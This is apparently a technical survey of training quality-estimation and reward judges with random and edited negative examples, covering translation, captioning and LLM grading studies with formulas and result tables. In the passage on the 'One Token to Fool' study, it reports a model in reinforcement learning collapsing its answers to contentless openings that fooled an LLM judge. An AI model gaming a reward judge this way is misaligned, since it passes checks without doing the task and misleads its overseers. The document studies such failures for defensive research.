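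The improvement was real, since CometKiwi's selection beat random selection on almost every measure, including overlap with the reference translations. But the scores weren't enough to determine which judge had selected the best data.

The second case, minimum Bayes risk decoding, had larger effects. A translation model produced 20 candidates, and the system kept the one with the highest average score from a metric that used the other candidates as references. The table compares this method with ordinary decoding for English–Chinese. BLEURT is another trained metric, and chrF measures overlap with the reference.

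| How the system chose its translation | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 87.2 | 72.9 | 81.2 | 43.2 |
| By COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 39.8 |
| By BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 81.7 | 38.9 |

Each metric favoured the system that used it. CometKiwi's scores rose as well, although it wasn't used to make the choice. A common precaution is to evaluate with a different metric, but trained metrics often learn from similar data and can make the same mistakes. The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because a good translation can use different words from the reference.

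Comparing individual translations gave clearer evidence. Pombal and colleagues first compared a larger and a smaller translation model, neither of which used a metric to choose its output. COMET and chrF agreed on which translation was better more than 70% of the time. When COMET chose the output, about a third of the translations scored higher on COMET but lower on chrF. Even where chrF didn't change, COMET's score rose by almost 2 points on average. The team found the same kind of distortion when they compared COMET with human scores from WMT's 2024 contest.

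A proposed correction, MintAdjust, learns to predict the affected metric's score from many other metrics, using translations from systems that no metric has influenced. It then replaces the affected metric's score with this prediction. On the WMT 2024 data, it ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. It cannot remove errors that all the metrics share, because selection inflates the other metrics' scores too.

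## Adding unrelated pairs as negative examples

The most direct way to stop a judge from overrating unrelated pairs is to train it on some. Developers pair a source with an output that belongs to a different source, give the pair the lowest score, usually 0, and mix it with the pairs that people have scored. These pairs, called random negatives, take almost no work to produce, because two sentences drawn at random from a large collection are hardly ever translations of each other, so nobody has to read them to assign the score.

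Adding unrelated pairs as negative examples has had very different results. One judge went from finding 3% of translations to finding 97%, while another began giving good translations a score of 0.

### The best score with negatives in the data

Let L be the share of random negatives in the training data, q the average human score for a pair (written m(x, y) earlier), and p(y) the probability that the generator produces output y, averaged over all sources. The pair (x, y) can enter the data in two ways. Either the generator wrote y for x, which has probability (1 − L)p(x)G(y | x) and gives an average label of q, or the developers joined x and y at random, which has probability L × p(x)p(y) and gives a label of 0. The judge with the lowest expected squared error predicts the average of these labels:

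f(x, y) = q(1 − L)r ÷ ((1 − L)r + L), where r = G(y | x) ÷ p(y).

The ratio r measures how specific the output is to its source. If only one of 7,000 equally likely sources leads the generator to write a certain date, r is 7,000 for that source and 0 for all the others. If the generator wrote the same thing whatever the source, r would be 1 everywhere. For an output that people would score 1, the best predictions are:

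| r | One third negatives | Half negatives | Three quarters negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An ideal judge can no longer give a date a score of 1 for every source. For any output, r averages 1 over all sources, and the score rises more slowly as r grows, so the output's average score over random sources cannot exceed 1 − L. When half the examples are negatives, the limit is 0.5, and only an output that the generator writes for every source could reach it. A date that belongs to a single source would score about 1 for that source and 0 for every other.

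This also rules out Judge C, the invented judge that gives every date a 1. When half the examples are negatives, a judge that ignores the source can do no better than to give every date 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25 on each. Dates made up a fifth of the outputs in that example, so Judge C now has an average error of 0.05, while a judge that compares each date with the source has none.

Random negatives also make the judge underrate outputs that are correct but generic. Suppose a language model answers yes-or-no questions, always correctly, and the answer is "Yes" half the time. Then r is 2 for a correct "Yes", and with three negatives for every scored pair the best judge gives it 0.40. The score is this low because "Yes" is also the correct answer to many of the "unrelated" questions it is paired with, so those pairs are mislabeled as negatives. As r approaches 1, the score falls to q(1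 − L). Full sentences in translation are rarely this generic, so the problem matters more for short answers and stock replies.

Random negatives still leave some scores undetermined. If no generator in the data writes y for any source, then y appears in neither the scored pairs nor the random negatives, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This happens with a plausible mistake that the training engines don't make, such as dropping a particular "not". It also happens with a bare date if the training data have dates only inside longer sentences, as seems likely for MLQE. The judge's scores for such outputs still depend on how it generalises.

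The formula also assumes unlimited data. With 7,000 sources and three negatives for each, the judge is trained on 28,000 of the 49 million possible pairs. It has to learn a rule that covers the rest, and checking every detail of the meaning is only one of the rules that would work.

### Large gains in finding translations

After training the judge on two English tasks, Kocyigit and colleagues added random negatives to its translation data and trained it on all three tasks together. They describe the procedure in full for a companion model, which makes the shortlists for large searches and was trained with three negatives per source. For the judge, they say only that they used a similar method, kept the human scores and gave the negatives a score of 0. If the judge also had three negatives per source, negatives made up three quarters of its translation data.

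The added pairs raised accuracy on the Tatoeba retrieval test for all four language pairs:

| Language pair | Without random negatives | With random negatives |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 3% | 97% |
| English–Chinese | 64% | 95% |
| Nepali–English | 53% | 86% |
| Sinhala–English | 46% | 74% |

Despite having far less translated text to learn from, the judge matched LaBSE on German and Chinese and beat it by a point on Nepali. On Sinhala it was well behind LaBSE but ahead of LASER, another sentence-embedding model, which found 55% after training on 796,000 Sinhala pairs. Adding the negatives improved results by an average of 47 points. Kocyigit and colleagues put the gain at about 30, which fits the three language pairs other than German.

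This is strong evidence that the missing negatives were a major cause of the earlier failure, because the encoder and the scored translations stayed the same and the new pairs only recombined old sentences. But the retrieval test closely matches the new training, since both require the judge to tell a matching pair from random ones. The group also didn't report scoring the dates again, or training a judge with random negatives but without the English tasks.

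It is also not known how much the negatives reduce ordinary accuracy, because the paper's main table of correlations with human scores leaves out only the version of the judge trained with random negatives. In theory the reduction should be small, because the best score for a highly specific output is still very close to q. In practice the negatives can dominate training. Suppose the scored translations average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and there are three negatives labeled 0 for each of them. The difference between related and unrelated pairs then accounts for about 96% of the variance in the labels, so a judge could do very well on this data while learning little about what separates a good translation from a mediocre one.

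On BUCC, the contest with the hidden news sentences, the judge's F1 score was 85.4 for German and 75.1 for Chinese, compared with 95.9 and 93.0 for LaBSE. Kocyigit's group argue that these scores are too low because the contest counts any translation other than the hidden ones as an error. They read 200 of the supposed errors and considered 155 good translations.

Some of the printed examples are less convincing. In one, the German sentence gives an average household of 3.55 people and an average family of 3.54, while the English sentence gives 4.05 and 4.32. In another, the German sentence is about universities in the Netherlands that teach German language and culture, while the English sentence is about universities in the United States that offer Dutch studies. The sentences in each pair share a topic and much of their wording but disagree on the facts. Random negatives would rarely prepare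 a judge for such pairs, because two sentences drawn at random are seldom this similar.

### A judge that began scoring good translations 0

To correct their English–Hebrew judge's erratic scores for unrelated sentences, Siani and colleagues added 200,000 random negatives (unrelated pairs with a score of 0) to their 200,000 scored pairs and retrained the judge. Its correlation fell from 0.85 to roughly 0.2 at best, and it tended to give 0 even to very good translations. In response, they halved the number of negatives to 100,000, a third of the data.

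The proportion of negatives can't be the whole explanation, because Kocyigit's group seem to have used a higher one without such a collapse. The two experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Kocyigit and colleagues | Siani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | XLM-R, multilingual | BERT Base |
| Scored pairs | 7,000 per language pair, all scored by people | About 200,000, most with planted errors and scores set by rule |
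| Share of random negatives | Apparently three quarters | Half, then a third |
| Other training tasks | Sentence similarity and inference, in English | None |
| Form of the score | A number from 0 to 1 | Apparently one of a few grades |
| Test after adding negatives | Finding translations | Correlation with the assigned scores |

The pretrained model may matter most. "BERT Base" usually refers to a model trained only on English. If Siani and colleagues used that version, it would have had little basis for matching a Hebrew sentence to an English one. Training had also been difficult before negatives were added. On their first dataset, about 14,000 translations graded by a linguist, TransQuest never got above a correlation of 0.1, and the other judges gave nearly everything a 3. Most of those translations had grades of 3 or 5, so the judges had little variety to learn from.

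The paper describes a model that sorts translations into grades, which suggests a more specific explanation. Such a model normally outputs the most probable grade. If it never learned to use the English source, and half its training pairs were negatives, any Hebrew sentence would be as likely to come from an unrelated pair as from a real one. Grade 0 would then have a probability of one half, and the other grades would split the rest, so the model would output 0 almost every time.

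If a third of the pairs are negatives, a judge that ignores the source gives grade 0 a probability of one third. Another grade becomes more likely than 0 if the Hebrew alone gives it a probability above 50% among the real pairs. This will often happen here, because many of the planted errors are visible in the Hebrew. On this account, cutting the negatives to a third of the pairs would restore the correlation even though the judge still ignored the source. If a judge trained to predict a number with squared error ignored the source, it would instead multiply all its scores by 1 − L, which leaves the correlation unchanged.

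This explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to check by giving the later judges unrelated pairs again. Siani's group don't report doing so. They do report correlations for several larger datasets, which also contained translations with scrambled word order. The correlation was 0.65 for a set of 500,000 pairs with mostly middling scores, 0.88 for 430,000 pairs spread evenly over the six grades from 0 to 5, and 0.92 for random samples of one million and four million. If the test set also contained unrelated or scrambled pairs, some of this improvement could come from recognising them, which is much easier than grading real translations.

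### Much smaller shares

A large share of negatives may not be necessary. In the formula, any nonzero share gives a pair with an r of 0 a score of 0, whatever the value of L. A smaller share also lowers the scores of generic outputs less. With 1% negatives, a correct output with an r of 1 keeps 99% of its score. But mistakes on unrelated pairs then add little to the training loss, so the judge needs more data or a better starting model to learn from so few negatives.

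In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained Google's translation judge, a model with 13 billion parameters, in two stages. The first used direct assessment scores and the second used mainly MQM scores, which run from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). The researchers added artificial examples of known weak spots to both stages, including empty translations, random words, truncated translations, and fluent sentences unrelated to the source. For each unrelated sentence, they took a reference translation of another source, in the right language and of similar length, and labelled it 25. Each kind of artificial example appeared once for every 100 human-scored translations in the first stage and once for every 5,000 in the second.

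The test paired each bad translation with a good one of the same source and measured how often the judge scored the bad one worse. The table gives the results when the judge had no reference translation. The last column is a standard measure of agreement with human rankings of English–German translations.

| Training data | Unrelated translation scored worse | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
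| MQM scores in the second stage | 82.4% | 60.1% |
| Direct assessment scores added to the second stage | 95.3% | 59.2% |
| Artificial examples added to both stages | 99.3% | 60.3% |
| Both additions | 99.4% | 59.5% |

All the accuracies in the middle column are multiples of a seventh of a percent, so the test probably had 700 cases. The artificial examples alone would then have cut the number of errors from 123 to 5. Agreement with people hardly changed. The artificial examples lowered it by less than half a point for the two other language directions in the main evaluation, Chinese–English and English–Chinese. Juraska's group trained each version only once, so differences of that size could be due to chance.

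Adding more human scores alone removed about three quarters of the errors, although none of those scores were for unrelated pairs. One likely reason is that the added scores covered more languages. The MQM scores came from four language pairs and the test covered eight, and Juraska and colleagues suspect that the second stage made the judge lose some of what it had learned about the others. Its predecessor, MetricX-23, scored 96.4% without any unrelated pairs in training. Part of the problem the artificial examples fixed may therefore have been damage from the second stage rather than a basic inability to compare source and translation.

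The test was also fairly easy. The judge only had to score an unrelated sentence below a good translation, so it could pass even if it scored the unrelated sentence fairly high. The unrelated sentences were of ordinary length, so the test provides little evidence of how the judge scores bare dates.

Later judges still use the method, but there has been little further testing of it. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, the next version still includes a small proportion of the same artificial examples in both training stages. The paper measures that version's agreement with human scores but doesn't repeat the test on unrelated translations.

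*HydraQE* (Krahn and Fosler-Lussier, 2026) adapted the idea for a judge that scores a written translation against audio of the original speech. The judge has one scoring layer trained on human scores and two trained to imitate existing translation judges. Training began entirely on artificial examples, including unrelated translations with a score of 0. Over the first 5,000 of 70,000 steps, artificial examples fell to 0.5% of the data that people hadn't scored.

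Krahn and Fosler-Lussier trained only the two imitating layers on the unrelated pairs, because training the human-score layer on them made it slightly less accurate. They think this happened because scores set by a rule are distributed differently from the scores people give. The human-score layer, which supplies three quarters of the judge's final score, therefore never learned directly from an unrelated pair, though it shares an encoder with the layers that did.

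HydraQE predicted human scores better than the text-based judges it was compared with, but it still scored bad translations too high, even though its artificial examples included shortened and corrupted translations as well as unrelated pairs. The formula predicts that unrelated pairs won't fix this problem. A bad translation of the right source usually has a high r, so its best score is still about q, and unrelated pairs give the judge no new information about q.

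### An improvement from leaving them out

In *FrugalScore*, Kamal Eddine, Shang and colleagues (2021) found that a judge did better without unrelated pairs. They trained small models to imitate BERTScore, a computationally intensive measure of how similar two texts are. The training data had four sources: summaries of the same article, paraphrases made by translating a sentence into another language and back, passages that a model had reconstructed from damaged copies, and random pairs. They included the random pairs because they worried that a model trained only on related texts might treat any two texts as similar.

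They then left out each source in turn while keeping the total at 120,000 pairs. Leaving out any of the first three lowered the correlation with human scores, but leaving out the random pairs raised it, for both summaries and translations. Kamal Eddine's group conclude that negative examples are unnecessary, and suggest this is because evaluation datasets rarely contain completely unrelated texts.

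That reason limits what the result can show about unrelated pairs. A test without them can measure the harm random negatives do but not their benefit. The judge also differs from the others in this section because it compares an output with a reference, and its random pairs were given their BERTScore instead of 0. The experiment does suggest that random negatives can take the place of training examples that would teach the judge finer distinctions. Without random negatives, each of the other sources supplied 40,000 pairs instead of 30,000.

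### What captions of other images teach

A more recent experiment used random negatives alone, without human scores. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built judges that score image captions. In their main design, the image and caption pass through Qwen3-VL, an existing vision-language model whose weights stay fixed. A single trainable layer, with 2,048 weights in the smallest version, turns the model's internal vectors into a score. The judge is trained to score a real caption from the web higher than a worse one.

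In one version, the worse caption was the caption of another image. The group retrained the whole 2-billion-parameter model, and it learned to choose the real caption 99% of the time. On Multimodal RewardBench, a set of 4,711 pairs of responses with a known better response in each, it was right 55.9% of the time. The same model without any judge training, ranking responses by the probability it assigned them, was right 56.3% of the time. That difference is well within chance for this many pairs, so it is safer to conclude that the training achieved nothing than that it did harm. In the safety and bias category, the trained judge was right only 22.4% of the time. Li's group attribute this low score to a preference about length and style that the training had strengthened.

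The same happened with images. A judge trained to distinguish an image made for a prompt from one made for a different prompt was right at least 93% of the time on new examples of that kind. On a benchmark of generated images it scored 52.7%, slightly below the 53.2% it would have scored by always giving the same answer.

Their explanation starts from the training loss. Write s⁺ for the score of the real caption, s⁻ for the score of the worse one, and β for a fixed scaling factor. The loss for one comparison is

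−log σ(β(s⁺ − s⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

Take two image–caption pairs, a and b. Let P be the probability that a pair appears in training as a real one, and Q the probability that it appears as a negative. Training shows a as the better pair with probability P(a)Q(b), and b as the better pair with probability P(b)Q(a). The loss is lowest when the difference between the scores matches the logarithm of these odds:

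β(s(a) − s(b)) = log(P(a) ÷ Q(a)) − log(P(b) ÷ Q(b)).

The best score for a pair is therefore log(P ÷ Q) ÷ β, plus a constant. When the negatives are captions of random other images, P ÷ Q is the same ratio r as before, the probability of the caption given the image divided by the caption's overall probability. Its logarithm, called pointwise mutual information, measures how strongly the caption and the image go together. The formula doesn't include the human score q because no human scores were supplied.

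A caption can be related to an image without being accurate. Li and colleagues show this with a simplified model in which a caption has a topic and is either correct or incorrect. Suppose that 90% of captions are correct, whatever the topic and the image, and that captions about horses are 50 times as common for a certain photograph as they are in general. Then r is (50 × 0.9) ÷ 0.9 for a correct caption about horses and (50 × 0.1) ÷ 0.1 for an incorrect one. Both are 50, so the best judge gives them the same score.

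The result assumes that mistakes have nothing to do with the image, which isn't quite true of real captions. People write "three horses" more often for photographs of three horses than for photographs of two, so an exact r would be lower for the wrong number. In practice, though, training does little to teach the judge this difference. A caption taken from a random image is usually about a different topic, so the judge can get nearly every comparison right by recognising the topic, and at 99% accuracy few errors remain for it to learn from.

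The theory also applies only approximately to the judges the group trained. It allows the score to be any function, while most of their judges could only compute a weighted sum of fixed features. It also assumes that every negative could have been a real pair, but an image matched with another image's caption usually couldn't.

For translation judges, this helps explain how a judge trained with random negatives can do so well in retrieval and still accept a pair of sentences with different household sizes. Random negatives teach the judge r, and a rough version of r that tracks the topic is enough to pick the right translation out of 1,000 everyday sentences. The judge has to learn q from the human scores in the rest of the data. Li's judges had no such scores, so their failure doesn't mean that random negatives are useless when added to human-scored data. The group's final recipe still takes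 about 15% of its negatives from other images. The rest are altered versions of the real caption, many of them with a single fact changed.

Random negatives can apparently also work without human scores in some settings. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on web documents cut in two. According to Li's group, which shares several members with Fan's, the models learned to prefer a document's true continuation to those of other documents. The models improved steadily on two versions of RewardBench, a standard test for text reward models, when trained on 11 million tokens of mostly mathematical text.

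The outcome may have differed because the text covers a narrow range of topics. If nearly all the documents are about mathematics, topic is a much weaker clue to whether a pair is unrelated, and the model has to rely on whether the continuation follows from what came before. A direct test would be to train two judges on the same number of negatives, one with outputs drawn from the whole collection and the other with outputs on the same topic as the source.

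## Making negative examples by damaging good outputs

Random negatives teach a judge to detect when an output is about a different topic from its source. To teach it to detect errors in on-topic outputs, developers can damage a good output in a controlled way and give the damaged copy a lower score. This copy, called an edited negative, keeps the original's topic and often its length and style, so the error is the main difference between them.

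Edits could also supply examples of wrong dates. Without such examples, the judge can score a translation well even when its date doesn't match the source. A developer could change "10 June 1981" to "12 June 1981" in a correct translation and give the result a low score. The training data would then include a mistake that the translation engine never makes. But the developer has to know in advance that dates are a problem.

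### One changed word

Li and colleagues, whose caption judges learned little when the negatives were captions of other images, made most of their negatives by editing correct captions. In their example, a program changes "red" to "blue" in the caption "two brown horses beside a red fence". Both versions have the same topic and length, so only the image shows which colour is right. These edits need no annotator, and the program made 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

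Their simplified model of captions shows why this helps. Suppose again that 90% of captions are correct, and that an edit turns a correct caption into an incorrect one and an incorrect one into a correct one. Write Δ for the score of the correct version minus the score of the incorrect one. The original is the correct version in 90% of pairs, so the average loss is

−0.9 log σ(βΔ) − 0.1 log σ(−βΔ).

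The loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) is 0.9, so βΔ is log 9, or about 2.2. With captions of other images as negatives, the best Δ was zero. Training on edits therefore teaches the judge to score the accurate caption higher, even though one original in ten is wrong. If most originals were wrong, the best Δ would be negative and the judge would learn to score errors higher. This calculation is simplified, because changing a colour in a wrong caption seldom makes it right.

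An edit also doesn't force the judge to use the image. Suppose nine in ten captions about red or blue fences say "red", and the program swaps the two colours. A judge that always picks the caption that says "red" would be right 90% of the time without the image. A partial-input test that hides the image would reveal this shortcut.

### Edited captions against rated responses

Li's group compared their edits with RLAIF-V, a public set of paired responses about images in which AI feedback determined which response was better. They used 15,000 pairs of each kind and a Qwen3-VL model with 2 billion parameters. In the "frozen" runs, they trained only the scoring layer. The first benchmark column covers the five Multimodal RewardBench categories that the group considered informative. VL-RewardBench is a second set of paired responses.

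| Training pairs | Model | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word edits | Frozen | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Mixed edits, with some unrelated captions | Frozen | 58.4% | 67.9% |
| RLAIF-V | Frozen | 54.4% | 66.0% |
| RLAIF-V | Retrained | 61.3% | 73.5% |

Li and colleagues report that the edits gave an advantage of 3 to 5 points with a frozen model, but the four comparisons in their table range from 1.9 to 4.9. The edited captions were also much longer than the RLAIF-V responses, so the judges trained on them saw more than twice as much text. When the group retrained the whole model on RLAIF-V, the retrained model beat the frozen judges on Multimodal RewardBench. It also led on VL-RewardBench, but that lead is less reliable because about a quarter of the test overlaps with RLAIF-V. On the rest of the test, the judge trained on one-word edits scored 74.7% and the retrained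 model scored 72.7%.

Damaging each caption more made the training task easier but didn't make the judge better. With one edit per caption, the judge picked the original in 82% of new pairs, and with an average of 13.6 edits it did so in 99.6%. But its overall accuracy on each benchmark changed by less than a point.

The choice of edits mattered more than the benchmark total suggested. Li and colleagues ranked the edits by how much each one lowered the score from CLIP, a widely used model that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one judge on the quarter of the edits with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. The two judges were nearly tied on Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On the part of VL-RewardBench that tests for hallucinations (details that are not in the image), they scored 72.0% and 78.4%. That part has 749 pairs, so a gap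 this large is unlikely to be due to chance. On reasoning questions the first judge did better, with 63.4% against 56.8%, but that part has only 317 pairs.

In the 4-billion-parameter version, the judge trained on the large drops scored 76.5% on hallucinations, and the one trained on the small drops scored 72.1%. Conspicuous errors might be more useful for training than subtle ones, but the position of the errors could also explain the gap. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text, and these captions averaged 150 words. In 43% of the pairs the edit came after that point, so CLIP's score didn't change. The quarter with the smallest drops came from these pairs, so the two judges may differ because one learned from errors near the start of a caption and the other from errors further on.

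### Fixed penalties for Hebrew errors

Training a judge to predict scores requires a score for each damaged output, and the simplest way to set one is to subtract a fixed penalty for each type of edit. Siani and colleagues, who had also tried random negatives, inserted agreement errors using lists of Hebrew words marked with gender and number. They subtracted one point from the translation's score, which was at most 5, for one error and two points for two errors. They later changed the word order as well, subtracting one point for swapping neighbouring words, two for moving words two places forward, and three for shuffling the words at random. They made about 20 such variants of each translation.

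These penalties don't depend on how much an edit changes the meaning. Hebrew word order is fairly flexible, so some swaps probably leave an acceptable sentence, but each swap still lowers the score by a point.

Siani's later judges reached correlations of 0.65, 0.88 and 0.92, which are hard to interpret for the same reason. As far as the paper explains, the test data came from the same editing process as the training data. The judge may therefore have reached 0.92 by recognising the edits and learning their penalties, so the figure is weak evidence of how it would score a translation engine's mistakes. If the team split the data at random, variants of the same sentence would also have ended up in both sets.

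Some of the rise from 0.65 to 0.88 may be due to range restriction, because the scores were mostly middling in the first dataset and evenly spread from 0 to 5 in the second. If each test set had the same spread as its training set, and the middling scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, a correlation of 0.65 would imply random errors with a standard deviation of about 1.17 points. Evenly spread scores have a standard deviation of 1.71, so a judge with errors of the same size would reach a correlation of 0.83 on the second test set.

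A more informative test uses edits only in training. Dušek, Sevegnani and colleagues did this in *Automatic Quality Estimation for Natural Language Generation* (2019), with an updated version of Dušek's 2017 judge for programs that turn data into sentences. They introduced up to four errors per sentence by removing, duplicating, replacing or adding words, and usually lowered the rating by one point for each error. They also trained the judge to rank a less damaged version of a sentence above a more damaged one.

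Dušek and colleagues found that the judge's correlation with human ratings of real outputs rose from 0.253 without edits to 0.347 with edited program outputs, and to 0.369 when they also added edited human-written sentences. The average error of the predicted ratings got slightly worse, from 0.917 to 0.925 points on a six-point scale. The edits therefore helped the judge rank real outputs, but the penalties didn't make its predicted ratings more accurate.

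### Answers with no content

Training a judge on damaged outputs can also protect it against outputs that a generator rarely writes until it is rewarded for them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran into this problem while training a language model with reinforcement learning. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given a question, the model's response and the correct answer, and decided whether the response matched that answer. During training, the model's responses shrank to stock openings of fewer than 30 tokens that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept accepting them.

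The team then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten answers with no content. Each answer was either a stock opening or little more than punctuation. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these answers. The last column gives the highest rate for any one answer on any one set.

| Judge | Average accepted | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
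| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on the same answers and 20,000 truncated ones | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Zhao and colleagues made the truncated answers by having GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 of the training questions step by step, then keeping only the first sentence of each solution and labelling it wrong. None of the ten test answers appeared in this material. The label is more dependable than a fixed penalty because a first sentence that only restates the task can't match the correct answer.

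The additional negatives didn't make the judge too strict. On 500 responses that the researchers graded themselves, its agreement with them was 0.90 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The judge trained without truncated answers reached 0.91.

Most of the improvement over the untrained 7B model came from the 160,000 ordinary graded answers, which cut false acceptances from 12.6% to 1.1%. The truncated answers mainly removed the worst remaining cases. Qwen2.5-72B, which had itself accepted the stock openings, labelled the 160,000 ordinary answers. The smaller judge mostly didn't learn this fault, probably because answers with no content were rare among those Qwen2.5-72B labelled.

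One generator's error profile can't explain this failure, because the judge had a reference answer and general-purpose models not trained to grade any particular generator failed too. Leaving the question out of the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false acceptance rate on grade-school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. The judge may have been solving the problem itself and crediting the response with the result, but Zhao's group did not settle on an explanation.

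### Inserted errors and natural ones

Developers can insert only the errors they think of. Siani and colleagues report that commercial engines often mistranslate English idioms into Hebrew. Their own edits included no such errors, but they plan to add some.

A judge that catches inserted errors may miss natural ones, even when the edits cover the right kind of error. Goyal and Durrett (2021) compared inserted and natural errors directly in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. They trained judges to decide whether a news article supports a summary, using two kinds of artificial error. Rules created the first kind by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, inserting a negation or adding noise. The second kind came from a paraphrasing model, whose tenth-best paraphrase of a summary often contains a mistake.

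The judges were right more than 90% of the time on new examples of the kind they had trained on. The table shows the range of their accuracy on real summaries from two news datasets, where guessing would give 50%. CNN/Daily Mail summaries stay close to the article's wording, while XSum summaries condense the article into one sentence.

| Training data | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made by rules | 72.3–76.7% | 50.9–53.6% |
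| Errors made by paraphrasing | 64.4–72.1% | 51.6–54.2% |
| 2,000 XSum summaries labelled by people | 55.9% at best | 65.6–78.7% |

Goyal and Durrett attribute the drop to a mismatch between the errors the rules produce and the errors summarisers make. On XSum, 60% of one leading summariser's errors involved adding information that wasn't in the article. On CNN/Daily Mail, summarisers more often garbled an event while shortening or merging sentences. The rules produced few event errors, nearly all of them by swapping pronouns.

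The XSum result has a second possible cause. By an earlier estimate that Goyal and Durrett cite, about 75% of XSum's reference summaries contain unsupported or false information. The rules start from these summaries and treat them as correct, so most of the training examples labelled good were bad. This could push accuracy towards chance even if the inserted errors were realistic. CNN/Daily Mail has much more reliable reference summaries, so the drop in accuracy there, from over 90% to between 64% and 77%, is better evidence that artificial errors differ from natural ones.

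Human labels worked far better on XSum with only 2,000 examples, especially when they marked which words were wrong. But those examples came from the same summarisers as the test summaries. On CNN/Daily Mail, the best judge trained on the human labels reached only 55.9%, well below the judges trained on artificial errors for that dataset. Natural errors from one set of summarisers were therefore less useful for training than errors that suited the summarisers being judged.

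In *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Geng, Lai and colleagues (2025) found that translation judges also do better when trained on more natural errors. They compared three ways of damaging a reference translation, trained a judge on each kind of data without any human scores, and tested the judges on translations that professionals had marked for errors. The table gives the rank correlations on WMT's 2023 test data.

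| Source of the errors | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Words masked and replaced using a translation model | 0.241 | 0.065 |
| Errors written by GPT-4 | 0.121 | 0.305 |
| A translation model's own output, kept close to the reference | 0.358 | 0.375 |

In the third method, the translation model generates its own translation but keeps a word from the reference wherever it assigns that word a high enough probability. The remaining differences from the reference are mostly errors the model would make on its own. Geng and colleagues say that replacing masked words makes a translation less fluent, while GPT-4 produces fluent errors that an advanced translation engine would be unlikely to make. For comparison, CometKiwi, a larger judge trained on human scores, reached 0.405 and 0.404.

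The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of natural errors, because the methods also differ in how they grade severity, and the GPT-4 set had only 10,000 examples. The third method has a consistent advantage across the two language pairs, but the ranking of the first two reverses.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether the problem disappears when the inserted errors include nearly all the natural ones. They trained small language models to notice and correct their own mistakes, using worked solutions to multiplication problems and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the solutions they inserted wrong steps, each followed by an acknowledgement of the mistake and the right step.

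The models detected inserted errors much more often than natural ones. On Sudoku, one model detected 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, another detected 83% of inserted errors and 20% of natural ones, although the insertion method could produce almost all of the natural errors. When Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 artificial errors for the step where a model had gone wrong, the exact natural error was among them in at least 95% of cases.

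They conclude that natural errors depend on their context in a way that inserted errors do not. A model makes a particular slip at a given step because it assigns the wrong result a high probability there. A random change usually produces a result with a low probability, and the model may learn to detect that without checking the arithmetic. A separate judge might do better than these models, which had to catch errors typical of their own base model. The results also call for caution because they include one exception, a model specialised in mathematics that still detected 78% of natural multiplication errors.

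### Marks that editing leaves

A judge can also learn to recognise editing itself. In one experiment, Li and colleagues paired human-written captions with a model's captions for the same images and always labelled the human caption as better. The judge was right only 36.0% of the time on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would give 50%. It had learned to tell human writing from a model's, which doesn't help when models wrote both responses. When choosing among a model's captions, it picked ones that mentioned absent objects more often than random choice would.

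Edits made by a program avoid this difference in authorship but can introduce other differences. Some of Li's edits dropped sentences or replaced the end of a caption, so the negatives were about 5% shorter than the originals on average. Of the resulting judges, one with 2 billion parameters favoured short responses and one with 8 billion favoured long ones. In the safety and bias category, where length largely determined the result, the smaller judge scored 99.8% and the larger one 18.7%.

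The group also tested whether their judges were simply penalizing edited text. Given a caption and a version with one inserted error, each judge preferred the original at least 93% of the time. When the edit left the caption true, the smaller judge chose the original 51.2% of the time, so it wasn't just penalizing edits. The larger judge chose the original only 29.1% of the time, and its preference for the edited text is hard to explain.

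Spotting a damaged copy didn't help the judges choose among real captions. In one test, 34.6% of a captioning model's default captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. When the larger judge chose from 16 captions per image, the figure was 37.6%, while perfect choices would have reduced it to 6.6%. The 16 captions differ in wording, length and detail as well as accuracy. An inserted error lowered a caption's score by only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores within a group of 16, so those other differences could easily outweigh an error.

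Training on edited negatives can also make a judge mark down harmless changes. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a picture of brown grass. CLIP scored "brown grass" at 0.236, "blue grass" at 0.240 and "chestnut grass" at 0.249, so the wrong colour scored slightly higher than the original caption. After training on edited negatives, a version of CLIP scored the same captions at 0.152, 0.143 and 0.134. It ranked blue below brown, but it ranked chestnut, which is also correct, below both. Every edit in its training data had made the caption wrong, so the model had no examples from which to learn that an edited caption can still be correct.

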